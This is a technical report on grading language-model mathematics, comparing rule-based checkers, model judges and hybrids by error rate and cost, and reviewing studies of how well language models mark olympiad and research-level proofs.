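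Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses its words. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* set it to 0 for the answer grader and fixed the random seed, while Li and colleagues used 0.2. Even with fixed settings, the servers that run a model can introduce small differences, so it is sensible to save every verdict. Grading a few hundred answers twice will show how often the verdict changes.

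A judge needs enough output tokens to reach its verdict. When Li and colleagues allowed only 8 tokens, xVerify could still reply, but general-verifier and the Qwen3 models produced no valid verdicts because they write their reasoning first. A score of zero for these models would reflect the limit, not their ability to compare answers.

The grading program can also misread the judge's verdict. If it searches the output for the string "correct", it will accept every answer the judge calls "incorrect". The prompt should require an exact format, and the program should treat any other output as unreadable.

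A grader needs a rule for unreadable verdicts before grading starts. Suppose a judge accepts 600 of 1,000 answers, rejects 380 and gives unreadable verdicts on 20. The score is 60.0% if those 20 count as wrong, 61.2% if the grader drops them and 62.0% if they count as right. Dropping them can bias a comparison between models, because one model may write more of the long or unusual answers that lead to unreadable verdicts. A better procedure is to run the judge once more on those answers, send any that remain unreadable to a person, and publish the number of unreadable verdicts.

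## Combining rules and a model judge: error rates and cost

Rule-based checkers seldom accept wrong answers, so most hybrid graders run the rules first. If the rules accept an answer, it counts as right and grading stops. If they reject it or cannot parse it, a model judge compares it with the answer key and makes the final decision.

No later stage reviews the answers that the rules accept, so the rules' false positives are never corrected. Xin's cascade accepts 10,001 when the key is 10,000, and even an excellent judge would not change that. The safest design is a strict first stage that sends doubtful matches, such as those that depend on a loose tolerance, to the judge.

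### The combined error rates

Let $r_1$ and $f_1$ be the recall and false-positive rate of the rules, and let $r_2$ and $f_2$ be the judge's rates on the answers that the rules reject. The hybrid loses a right answer only if both stages reject it, and a wrong answer gets through if either stage accepts it. The combined recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$ are therefore

$$R = 1-(1-r_1)(1-r_2), \qquad F = 1-(1-f_1)(1-f_2).$$

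Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 answers are right, and the rules accept 86% of the right answers and 0.5% of the wrong ones. They accept 5,160 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and reject 840 right answers and 3,980 wrong ones. The 4,820 rejected answers go to a judge that accepts 80% of the right ones and 3% of the wrong ones, which adds 672 right answers and about 119 wrong ones to those accepted.

| | Rules only | Rules, then judge |
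|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 5,160 | 5,832 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 | 139 |
| Wrong verdicts | 860 | 307 |
| Reported score (true score 60%) | 51.8% | 59.7% |

The hybrid gives about 307 wrong verdicts, rejecting 168 right answers and accepting 139 wrong ones. These errors nearly cancel out, so the score of 59.7% makes the hybrid look almost perfect.

The formulas use the judge's rates on the answers the rules reject, so they do not assume that the two stages err independently. The judge's false-positive rate on these answers is almost the same as its rate on all wrong answers, because the rules reject nearly all wrong answers. But the right answers that reach the judge are the ones written in unusual forms, so a judge that recognises 95% of all right answers may have much lower recall on these.

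### When a judge makes the grades worse

When the judge accepts an answer that the rules rejected, it removes an error if the answer is right and adds one if the answer is wrong. Adding the judge therefore reduces the total number of errors only if more than half of such answers are right. In the example, 672 of 791 are right, or 85%.

On a hard test, the same judge can make grading less accurate. If only 500 of the 10,000 answers are right, a true score of 5%, the rules accept 430 of them and about 48 wrong answers. The judge then accepts 56 of the right answers that the rules rejected, but also another 284 wrong ones. Wrong verdicts rise from 118 to 345, and the reported score rises from 4.8% to 8.2%. With these error rates, the judge reduces the number of wrong verdicts only if at least 21% of answers are right.

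A weak judge can also add errors on an easier test. The model judge that Cai and colleagues tested on MATH-500 accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. Their rules accepted none, so every wrong answer would reach the judge in a hybrid. If 60% of the answers were right, adding the judge would raise the share of wrong verdicts from 6.2% to 13.4%, even if it recovered all of the 10.4% of right answers that the rules had missed. This judge could reduce errors only if more than about 76% of the answers were right.

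### What a more expensive judge buys

Suppose a call to a small judge costs \$0.002 and a call to a large reasoning model costs \$0.16. Prices can differ this much when the small judge writes a single word and the large model writes pages of reasoning. Judging the 4,820 rejected answers would then cost about \$10 with the small judge and \$771 with the large model, compared with \$20 and \$1,600 for judging all 10,000 answers.

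If the large judge accepts 95% of the right answers among the rejects and 1% of the wrong ones, the results are:

| | Wrong verdicts | Reported score | Cost of judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 860 | 51.8% | \$0 |
| Rules, then small judge | 307 | 59.7% | \$10 |
| Rules, then large judge | 102 | 60.2% | \$771 |

The small judge removes 553 wrong verdicts at less than two cents each. Replacing it with the large judge removes another 206, at about \$3.70 each. In general, the more expensive judge is worthwhile if

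$$\text{cost of a wrong verdict} > \frac{\text{extra price per call}}{\text{reduction in the judge's error rate on the rejects}}.$$

Here each extra error removed costs \$0.158 divided by 4.3%, or about \$3.67. Even with a perfect judge at \$0.16 a call, it would cost about \$2.65. That is hard to justify for a single benchmark score, which barely changes. It may be reasonable if each verdict matters to someone, or if two models have close scores and the small judge treats their styles of answer differently.

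A cheaper option is to have the large judge review only the 791 answers that the small judge accepted, which would cost \$127. This could remove many of the 119 false positives, but it would not recover the 168 right answers that the small judge rejected.

If only the overall score matters, the large judge could check a random sample of the answers the rules reject. Gupta and Joshi describe a training method that sends about 10% of rule rejections to a small judge to estimate how many correct answers the rules reject. In the example, a 10% sample would take 482 calls and cost \$77 with the large judge. Sampling would add about ±1.5 percentage points of uncertainty to the score and leave most individual verdicts uncorrected.

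Better rules remove errors at almost no cost, but they do not make grading much cheaper. If the rules' recall rose from 86% to 93%, they would wrongly reject 420 correct answers instead of 840, but 4,400 answers would still go to the judge. Most of the cost comes from confirming that wrong answers are wrong, so a hard test costs more to grade than an easy one.

### A test on 8,000 answers

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested rule-based graders, model judges and hybrids of the two on the same answers. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four sets of mathematical training problems and collected two model responses to each question, 8,000 in all. GPT-4o labelled whether each extracted answer was equivalent to the answer key.

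To check the labels, two people judged 1,000 examples, 800 from these four sets and 200 from a science set. Their agreement with GPT-4o was good overall (Cohen's kappa of 0.93), but this does not show how accurate the labels are on the answers that the rules reject, which are probably also the hardest to label.

The researchers tested three rule-based checkers on the answers from one strong model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Precision was about 99% or higher throughout, but recall varied:

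| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% |

The often-quoted average of 86% is for the Verl checker, which mostly compares text. The other two checkers parse the mathematics and miss about half as many right answers. For example, the rules wrongly rejected $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$ where the key had the binomial coefficient $C_n^4$, and 45° where the key had $\pi/4$.

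Recall was also lower on the answers of stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex questions that only those models can solve. A checker that works well for one generation of models may therefore need retesting for the next.

They then gave ten model judges the answers that Math-Verify had not accepted. About 17% of these answers were correct, close to the 17.4% in the worked example. The table shows results for five of the judges, averaged over the four sets.

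| Judge | Precision on the rejects | Recall on the rejects | Precision of the hybrid | Recall of the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Math-Verify alone) | – | – | 99.5% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, untrained | 68% | 49% | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 84% | 51% | 99.0% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, untrained | 79% | 59% | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| xVerify-3B-Ia, trained | 90% | 78% | 99.4% | 98.1% |
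| general-verifier, trained | 90% | 86% | 99.1% | 98.8% |

The untrained judges raised Math-Verify's 93% recall by about 3 points, and the best trained judge raised it by about 6. Precision fell slightly on average but more on the hardest set, Skywork-OR1, where it dropped from 98.8% to about 95% with the smallest judges.

Using a judge's overall acceptance rate in the formula can overestimate the hybrid's recall, because the judge may do worse on the answers that the rules reject. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek judge accepted 92% of all right answers when it graded alone, but only 59% of the right answers that the rules had rejected. The formula predicts a recall of 99.4% for the hybrid from the 92% rate and 97.1% from the 59% rate. The measured recall was 96.4%, closer to the second prediction.

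Running the rules first also protects against a judge's mistakes on easy answers. On its own, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek judge accepted only 76% of right answers, apparently because it overthought simple comparisons. When Math-Verify ran first, the combined grader accepted 95.7%.

The comparison between trained and untrained judges is not quite fair, because both received the two answers but only the trained judges received the question. Some of the trained judges' advantage may come from the question, which can determine, for example, whether an angle in degrees is acceptable.

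The figures for the rejects are also based on few right answers. The researchers' baseline judge accepted each answer with 50% probability, so its recall should have been about 50%. On DeepScaleR it was 30%, which would be unlikely with more than a few dozen right answers. Small differences between judges on a single set are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

Li and colleagues found that General-verifier accepted 42% of wrong answers in mathematics, but its precision and recall here imply that it accepted only about 2% of the wrong answers among the rejects. One likely reason for the difference is that it read only the extracted answer here and the full response in their test, though the prompts and questions differed too. At a rate of 42%, it would accept nearly 1,700 wrong answers in the worked example and raise the reported score to about 76%.

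Its low rate also depends on receiving ordinary answers. In a separate test that replaced answers with meaningless text, general-verifier accepted 18.1% of the samples and xVerify-3B-Ia accepted none. In a hybrid, the rules send nearly all such text to the judge, so xVerify-3B-Ia may be the safer choice despite its lower recall.

### TinyV: a small judge for rejected answers

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to judge only the answers that a rule-based checker, Prime Verifier, rejects. The model, also called TinyV, receives the question, the key and the extracted answer, and returns "True" or "False" without an explanation.

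The training examples came largely from an audit of rejected answers. The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each of more than 250,000 problems four times. They kept the about 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer but failed Prime Verifier's check. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, then judged each response, and an answer counted as right only if both accepted it.

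By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected answers (38.5%) were right. The share was above 50% for one source, a set of Chinese school problems. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in the key or the answer, followed by formatting and notation. In one case the key was 6.46, and the model had given the exact value, 84/13 days.

The 38% is a share of the rejected responses, not of all the model's responses as the abstract says. It also isn't the false-negative rate, which is the share of right answers that were rejected. The model gave four responses to each of 250,000 problems, or about a million in total, so at most about 774,000 of the responses that weren't rejected could have been right. Prime Verifier therefore rejected at least about 10% of right answers, which is a high rate but much less alarming than 38%.

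The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 answers by hand and agreed with the models on 199. They did not check rejected answers that only one model, or neither, had accepted, so the audit may have missed some right answers. The audit's definition of "right" is also fairly generous. Its list of false negatives includes 85.71 for $600/7$ and 1.3% for 1.27%, which many graders would reject on purpose. TinyV learned from labels like these, so it may be too lenient for a test that requires exact answers.

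TinyV's training set had 159,000 examples, half of them correct. It included variants of correct answers that a language model had written to cover more formats.

Xu and colleagues found that training other models with TinyV took 6% longer per step than with Prime Verifier alone. A version of TinyV that wrote out its reasoning before the verdict gave similar results, but lengthened the training run from 18.7 hours to 53.7. Huang and colleagues' hybrid, whose judge also reasons before its verdict, added 25.7% to training time. The set-ups differ, but both results suggest that a second-stage judge should write as little as its accuracy allows. These percentages would not apply to grading a benchmark, because much of the time in training is spent generating responses and updating the model.

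Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's results do not include its false-positive rate. Without that rate, nobody can calculate the combined error rates, so a user would have to measure it on labelled rejects before relying on the scores.

### A benchmark graded by rules and judges

In *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (July 2026), Snopov and Magai used a hybrid grader to score 3,990 answers. The answers came from 15 models, each tested on 133 research-level problems with and without access to the computer algebra system SageMath. SymPy first simplified the difference between each answer and the key. Three model judges, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then voted on every answer SymPy had not accepted.

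| Stage | Answers |
|---|---|
| Accepted by SymPy | 1,564 (39.2%) |
| Sent to the judges | 2,426 (60.8%) |
| Accepted by the judges | 747 |
| Accepted in total | 2,311 (57.9%) |

The judges accepted 30.8% of the answers they received, and the answers they accepted made up nearly a third of all accepted answers. Most of these were equivalent to the key but written in a different form. With three judges, the second stage needed 7,278 calls, which would cost about \$15 or \$1,160, depending on which of the prices assumed above applies.

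The judges accounted for 23% to 44% of the accepted answers, depending on the model. Suppose two models, one at each end of this range, both have a final score of 70%. SymPy alone would have given them 54% and 39%, a 15-point gap caused entirely by how they wrote their answers. Snopov and Magai warn that small differences between models are fragile for this reason.

They also report that SymPy's verdict was correct in 81.3% of cases. They counted it as correct when it matched the hybrid's final verdict, so this figure is the share of answers on which the judges did not overrule SymPy. The judges were unanimous in 97.2% of cases, but they could have made the same mistakes. The judges were also among the 15 models tested, so each graded some of its own answers.

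Human review is a partial safeguard. The researchers inspected 30% of the judged answers, about 730, and used the human verdict for those. This is more checking than most benchmarks receive. But they do not report how often the human reviewers disagreed with the judges, so readers cannot estimate the errors in the other 70%.

Snopov and Magai suggest that a better symbolic checker could make most of the judging unnecessary. This is plausible because their first stage relied on simplification, and adding a numerical comparison would probably leave fewer answers for the judges.

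### Other orders

If the judge reads every answer and the rules check only those it rejects, the final verdicts are the same as with the usual order, provided the judge is consistent, because an answer still passes if either stage accepts it. But the judge reads 10,000 answers instead of 4,820, which roughly doubles the cost. Starting with a language model makes more sense when it only extracts or translates the answer and the rules give the verdict, as in *ASyMOB*.

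A hybrid grader can also accept an answer only if both the rules and the judge accept it, but this helps very little when the rules are precise. In the worked example, the rules accept 5,180 answers, of which only 20 are wrong. The judge would have to check all 5,180 to catch at most 20 errors, and it might reject some of the 5,160 right answers.

**A hybrid grader can run both the rules and the judge on every answer and send disagreements to a person.** This can work well when disagreements are rare. In *KCSAT-ML*, the judge and the program disagreed on 483 of 70,431 answers, so a person could have settled every case in a few days. Harder answers produce more disagreements, and the two kinds of disagreement are not equally useful to check. In the example, the judge accepts 791 answers that the rules reject. If a person graded all of these correctly, the number of wrong verdicts would fall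 from 307 to 188. Running the judge on the 5,180 answers that the rules accept could remove at most 20 more.

A person who reviews only the answers on which the two stages disagree will miss the 168 right answers that both reject. Finding such errors requires also reviewing a sample of the answers on which the stages agree.

**Rules alone.** Huang and colleagues recommend using rules alone where both their precision and their recall are high. Both are usually high for integers in a clearly marked box. Suppose the rules recognise 99.9% of 6,000 right integer answers and reject all 4,000 wrong ones. Only 6 of the 4,006 rejected answers are right, so rechecking them with a judge that accepts 3% of wrong answers would add 120 errors and remove at most 6. In training, Aggarwal and colleagues found that a strong model judge mattered most when answers were hard to check, and much less on a set with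 many numerical competition answers.

A test with several kinds of answers can grade each kind differently, as long as the answer key records the type. The grader can use exact comparison alone for integers, and rules followed by a model judge for formulas. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that Math-Verify can still fail on answers with several parts, so these also need the judge. The Skywork developers ran several rule-based checkers on the same model solutions and compared the verdicts with human judgements. Making this comparison separately for each type of answer would show which types need a judge.

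## Grading written proofs and partial credit with a language model

A proof needs a different kind of grader from a final answer because its conclusion is often printed in the question ("Prove that ...") or easy to guess. Luong and colleagues give an example from IMO-ProofBench, their set of 60 olympiad-style proof problems, in which the task is to find every strictly increasing function $g$ from the real numbers onto the real numbers with $g(g(x))=g(x)+20x$. OpenAI's o3 tried only functions of the form $g(x)=ax+b$, found $g(x)=5x$ and gave it as the only solution. This answer is right, so it would match an answer key. But o3 never ruled out other functions, so its solution would earn few marks or none in a competition.

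The grader of a written proof has to check whether each step follows. Comparing the text with a reference solution is not enough, because two valid proofs of the same theorem may have hardly a line in common. A language model grading a proof always receives the problem and the candidate's proof, and it may also receive a reference solution, a marking scheme or both.

### What a marking scheme adds

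*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes the grading scheme for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The problem is to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root.

| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to divisors whose degree is one less than the polynomial's | 1 |
| Show that two of these divisors have a zero coefficient in the same position | 2 |
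| Deduce that a shorter polynomial has two consecutive zero coefficients | 2 |
| Prove that the roots of such a polynomial cannot all be real and distinct | 2 |

The scheme also gives at most 5 points to a proof with a flawed last step and at most 3 to one that stops after the second step. The last step has two standard proofs, one using Rolle's theorem and one using Descartes' rule of signs, and either earns full credit.

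Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote such marking schemes from the reference solutions to 145 competition problems, and experts considered about 85% of them reasonable. The experts then used the schemes to mark 435 proofs by three language models. Ma and colleagues gave the same proofs to six model judges and varied what other material the judges received. The table shows how far each judge's marks were from the experts' on average, on a scale from 0 to 7.

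| Judge | Problem only | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every judge more than the reference solution did. Adding the reference solution to the scheme helped only o3, and the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Without either document, the judges graded too generously, by an average of 0.9 marks for o3 and 2.6 for GPT-4o.

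Some of the benefit comes from the judges using the same marking scheme as the experts. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme instead, its marks agreed less closely with the experts' marks. A grader meant to reproduce particular people's marks should therefore use their scheme.

The best instructions depend on the judge. o3 did best with flexible instructions, which told it to credit valid alternative proofs, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with instructions to follow the scheme literally. The final grader, ProofGrader, uses o3 with both documents and the flexible instructions. It takes the median of five runs, which lowers the average error from 0.98 marks for a single run to 0.93.

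A grading scheme seems to matter less when the judge only has to decide whether a proof is valid. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) tested a small open model, Qwen3-30B, on 204 competition proofs. Adding a scheme to one prompt raised precision only from 22.9% to 24.5%. The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect. A general-purpose prompt gave 18.3% precision and 99.9% recall, while a stricter prompt written for proofs gave 57.6% and 87.1%. This is compatible with Ma and colleagues' result, since a scheme mostly determines how much credit an incomplete proof gets, which doesn't affect a verdict of valid or invalid.

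### Eight marks or four

Luong and colleagues' grader, ProofAutoGrader, can give only four of the eight marks:

| Mark | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 7 | A complete and rigorous proof |
| 6 | A sound core argument with minor errors or small gaps |
| 1 | Substantial progress of a kind named in the problem's guidelines |
| 0 | Anything less |

This scale has no marks between 1 and 6. In the olympiad problem above, a candidate who completes the first three steps but makes a serious mistake in the last can get 5 points under the marking scheme. ProofAutoGrader's instructions rule out a 6 if the proof of a major component is missing, so the same work would probably get 1, the same mark as a proof with a single useful result. Luong and colleagues calculate that even a perfect grader limited to these four marks would have an average error of 3.9% on their set of 1,000 graded proofs. If that is a percentage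 of the seven points, it is about a quarter of a point.

The loss is small for most work, because olympiad graders give the great majority of solutions either 0 to 2 or 5 to 7 points. People also apply the full scale less consistently. In *REFGRADER*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) chose a four-level scale for their own annotations because they expected eight possible marks to lead to more disagreement and much more work.

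A mark can also mean different things in different schemes. On the 0–7 scale in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, a 5 is a valid proof with minor slips, but under Ma and colleagues' scheme a proof marked 5 may have a flawed lemma and so be invalid. A grader that converts marks into verdicts has to set its threshold to match the scheme. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues count only a 6 or 7 as correct when they use these proofs.

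The finer scale is most useful for ranking incomplete work. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and used different graders to pick the best one. The experts' marks averaged 4.14 points for ProofGrader's choices, 2.48 for those of a judge that gave only verdicts, and 4.62 for the best available proofs. But only 14 problems had a correct proof among the 16, so on the others the graders could only pick the best wrong proof. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues repeated the test with other judges and 32 judgements per proof. The proofs chosen using the 0–7 scale still had higher average marks, but the scale had no consistent advantage at finding correct proofs.

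### Why a high correlation says little about one mark

ProofAutoGrader is Gemini 2.5 Pro given a reference solution and guidelines for each problem. Luong and colleagues compared the average marks it gave to 14 public models with the experts' averages. The correlation was 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones. For 170 internal systems they had developed for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the correlation was 0.87 on the advanced problems.

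These figures compare averages over 30 problems, where many errors on individual proofs cancel out. Suppose the models' true average marks have a standard deviation of $s$, and the grader's errors on single proofs are independent, with a standard deviation of $e$. With $n$ problems, the correlation is about

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2/n}}.$$

If $s$ is 0.7 marks, $e$ is 1.5 marks and $n$ is 30, the correlation is 0.93, but if the errors follow a normal distribution, this grader is wrong by more than one mark on about half the proofs. The correlation would be the same if the grader gave every proof one mark too many. The correlation also depends on how much the models differ, so it may be lower for the internal systems only because they were more alike.

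Luong and colleagues also compared individual marks on all 840 proofs by the public models. The most common confusion was between "incorrect" (0) and "partial" (1). These differ by only one mark, but that mark decides whether the candidate gets any credit. They found that ProofAutoGrader tends to mark too high, and they recommend using it alongside human graders when individual marks have to be right.

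IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 graded proofs, directly tests single grades. The judge places each proof in one of four categories of roughly equal size, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best judge, o3, was right 54.0% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 44.3%. The judges had no reference solution or guidelines here, so ProofAutoGrader should do better. Some of the errors may come from how the categories are defined. The human marks 4, 5 and 6 all count as "almost" correct, but a proof worth 4 may well have a significant gap, which the judge's instructions describe as "partial".

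### Writing the marking scheme automatically

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues first had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark proofs in a single call, with no reference solution. They collected 385 solutions by language models to 2025 olympiad problems from MathArena, but kept only a small random share of the many that human graders had marked zero. On this reduced set, Gemini's marks had a correlation of 0.66 with the human marks, but the average error was 2.32 points. Giving every proof the average mark would have produced a smaller error, 1.87 points. Gemini could recognise complete proofs but almost never gave less than 3, even for work of little value.

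Their alternative, RefGrader, works in five steps, each with its own prompt:

1. Group the available reference solutions by approach.
2. Find the group most similar to the candidate's proof.
3. Break the matching reference solution into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. Divide seven points among these steps.
5. Look for errors in the candidate's proof and contradictions with the reference solution, then mark the proof using the scheme from step 4.

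Steps 1, 3 and 4 do not depend on the candidate's proof, so the grader can store their results for each problem. Every new proof then needs only two model calls.

The table compares versions of the grader on the reduced MathArena set and on 90 solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist problems. Kappa is quadratically weighted.

| Grader | Average error, MathArena | Kappa, MathArena | Average error, shortlist | Kappa, shortlist |
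|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, no reference | 2.32 | 0.36 | 1.76 | 0.43 |
| Matching reference solution, no scheme | 2.27 | 0.42 | 1.58 | 0.55 |
| All five steps | 1.49 | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| All five steps, more points for harder ideas | 1.33 | 0.72 | 1.19 | 0.72 |
| All five steps, points for milestones | 1.26 | 0.73 | 1.20 | 0.71 |

The last version gives points for proving the same intermediate results as the reference solution, or equivalent ones. Combining this method with extra points for harder ideas gave worse results than either method alone. Averaging several runs of the single-call grader did not help consistently, so RefGrader's advantage does not come simply from using more computation.

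The marking scheme made the largest difference, as it did in Ma and colleagues' test. This result is stronger evidence for schemes in one respect, because RefGrader wrote its own scheme rather than sharing one with the human graders. But Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote and graded the shortlist solutions, which could affect the marks. In Ma and colleagues' test, when it graded with both documents, it gave its own proofs 1.4 marks too many on average but was almost unbiased on o3's.

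### Proofs with planted errors

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, started from correct solutions instead of collecting a model's mistakes. For each of the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, they chose target marks at random and inserted errors that would reduce the solutions to those marks under the marking scheme. This produced 48 solutions, some with several errors. The most common errors were logical gaps (27), misapplied theorems (18) and conceptual errors (12).

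Two experts marked the solutions independently, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76. They gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and were within one mark of each other on 85%.

The October 2026 study tested 20 models. The table shows results for six of them, averaged over repeated single runs. The first three columns of figures are for judges that had both a reference solution and a marking scheme. A positive bias means the marks were too high.

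| Judge | Kappa | Average bias | Same mark as experts | Kappa with problem only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning on | 0.63 | −0.6 | 38.0% | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | +1.0 | 28.5% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.47 | +1.4 | 35.9% | 0.37 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.42 | +1.5 | 22.7% | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | +1.9 | 25.3% | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | +3.1 | 16.6% | 0.04 |

Even with a majority vote over 16 runs, no judge reached a kappa of 0.70, which Ospanov and colleagues treat as the minimum for automatic scoring. Most judges gave scores that were too high.

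GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-27B did better without the two documents. Ospanov and colleagues found that smaller models often failed to follow the reference solution and made things up instead. The test's design may also contribute. Each flawed proof is an altered copy of a correct solution, so a weak judge may overlook the change because the proof closely resembles the reference. With only 48 proofs on six problems, small differences between judges mean little.

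To improve the marks, Ospanov and colleagues used a bandit method, which divides a limited number of trials among options with unknown payoffs. Here the options are the eight marks. The model writes a justification for each mark, then acts as a judge and rates from 1 to 5 how fair the justification is. The program rescales this rating to a reward between 0 and 1. After trying every mark once, it chooses the mark $g$ with the largest value of

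$$\hat\mu_g+c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_g}},$$

where $\hat\mu_g$ is the mark's average reward so far, $N_g$ is the number of times the program has tried it, and $t$ is the current round. The second term favours marks with few trials. Ospanov and colleagues set $c$ to 0.25 and used 16 rounds.

Suppose that in the first eight rounds a mark of 3 gets a reward of 1, a mark of 4 gets 0.75 and the others get 0.5 or less. The program tries 3 again in round 9 and the reward is 0.5, so the average for 3 falls to 0.75. In round 10 the formula gives 1.13 for a mark of 3 and a higher value, 1.29, for a mark of 4, because the program has tried 4 only once, so it tries 4 next. In this way, most later trials go to plausible marks rather than clearly wrong ones.

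The paper reports a kappa 26.4% higher than with ProofGrader's prompt and a majority vote over 16 runs. That figure is the average of the relative gains for four models, and the gains were very uneven:

| Judge | ProofGrader's prompt, majority of 16 | Bandit method |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

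The method helped the three weaker judges, partly by making their grading less lenient, but it did not help the best one. It needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it cannot grade a proof of a new theorem.

### When every accepted proof is wrong

In November 2025, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues reported using GPT-5 to grade 48 proofs. A weaker model, GPT-OSS, had written 24 proofs for each of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. None of the proofs was correct, but GPT-5 accepted 7 of them, all with critical errors, so its precision was zero.

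The paper gives GPT-5's accuracy as "41/48 = 87.2%", but 41/48 is 85.4%. A grader that rejected everything would have scored 100%. Neither adding a reference solution nor taking the majority of five judgements solved the problem, which suggests that GPT-5 was repeating the same mistakes.

It accepted 14.6% of the wrong proofs, but the sample is small, so the true rate for proofs like these could be from about 6% to 28%. If a grader accepted 14.6% of the wrong proofs and 90% of the valid ones, about three quarters of the proofs it accepted would be wrong on a test where only 5% are valid. On Ma and colleagues' proofs, by contrast, the best models tell correct proofs from incorrect ones with more than 90% accuracy.

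Accuracy can also be high because of accidental patterns in the test set. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues graded the test proofs from Dekoninck and colleagues' Open Proof Corpus with a rule that involves no mathematics. It accepts a proof only if the text contains three hyphens in a row and does not contain the word "triangle". The rule was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 61.4% for GPT-4.1. It worked because most of the geometry proofs were wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which separated sections with hyphens, wrote more correct proofs than the other models. A fairer test would include right and wrong proofs by the same model for each problem.

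### What judges miss and what they reject too strictly

In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied errors in 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction would fix. They read each proof to the end because the first error is often a minor slip that comes before the fatal one.

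| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected with a sound explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

For the last column, another model compared each judge's explanation with the experts' analysis. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs but correctly explained the fault in only 55.1%. A correct verdict is therefore weak evidence that the judge found the real error, which matters if a student or developer will act on the explanation.

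Kong and colleagues sorted GPT-5.5's grading mistakes by type. Of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted, 74 contained reasoning errors, such as unjustified leaps, circular arguments and false claims. Another 25 had structural errors, such as an incomplete argument or a wrong reference to an earlier step. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, treating customary omissions, equivalent formulations and harmless choices of notation as serious errors.

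Two of ProofAutoGrader's mistakes illustrate these categories. The first is a reasoning error that it missed. The problem asks for a proof that $x^2+y^2+z^2+t^2\ge xyzt$ for positive numbers satisfying $2(x+y+z+t)\ge xyzt$. The candidate correctly used the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, $x+y+z+t\ge4\sqrt[4]{xyzt}$, and then concluded that

$$8\sqrt[4]{xyzt}\ge xyzt.$$

This does not follow, because $A\ge B$ and $A\ge C$ do not imply $B\ge C$. With $x=10$, $y=2$ and $z=t=1$, the condition in the problem holds ($28\ge20$), but the candidate's inequality fails, since its left side is about 16.9 and its right side is 20. ProofAutoGrader accepted the step as a substitution, while the human grader gave the proof 0.

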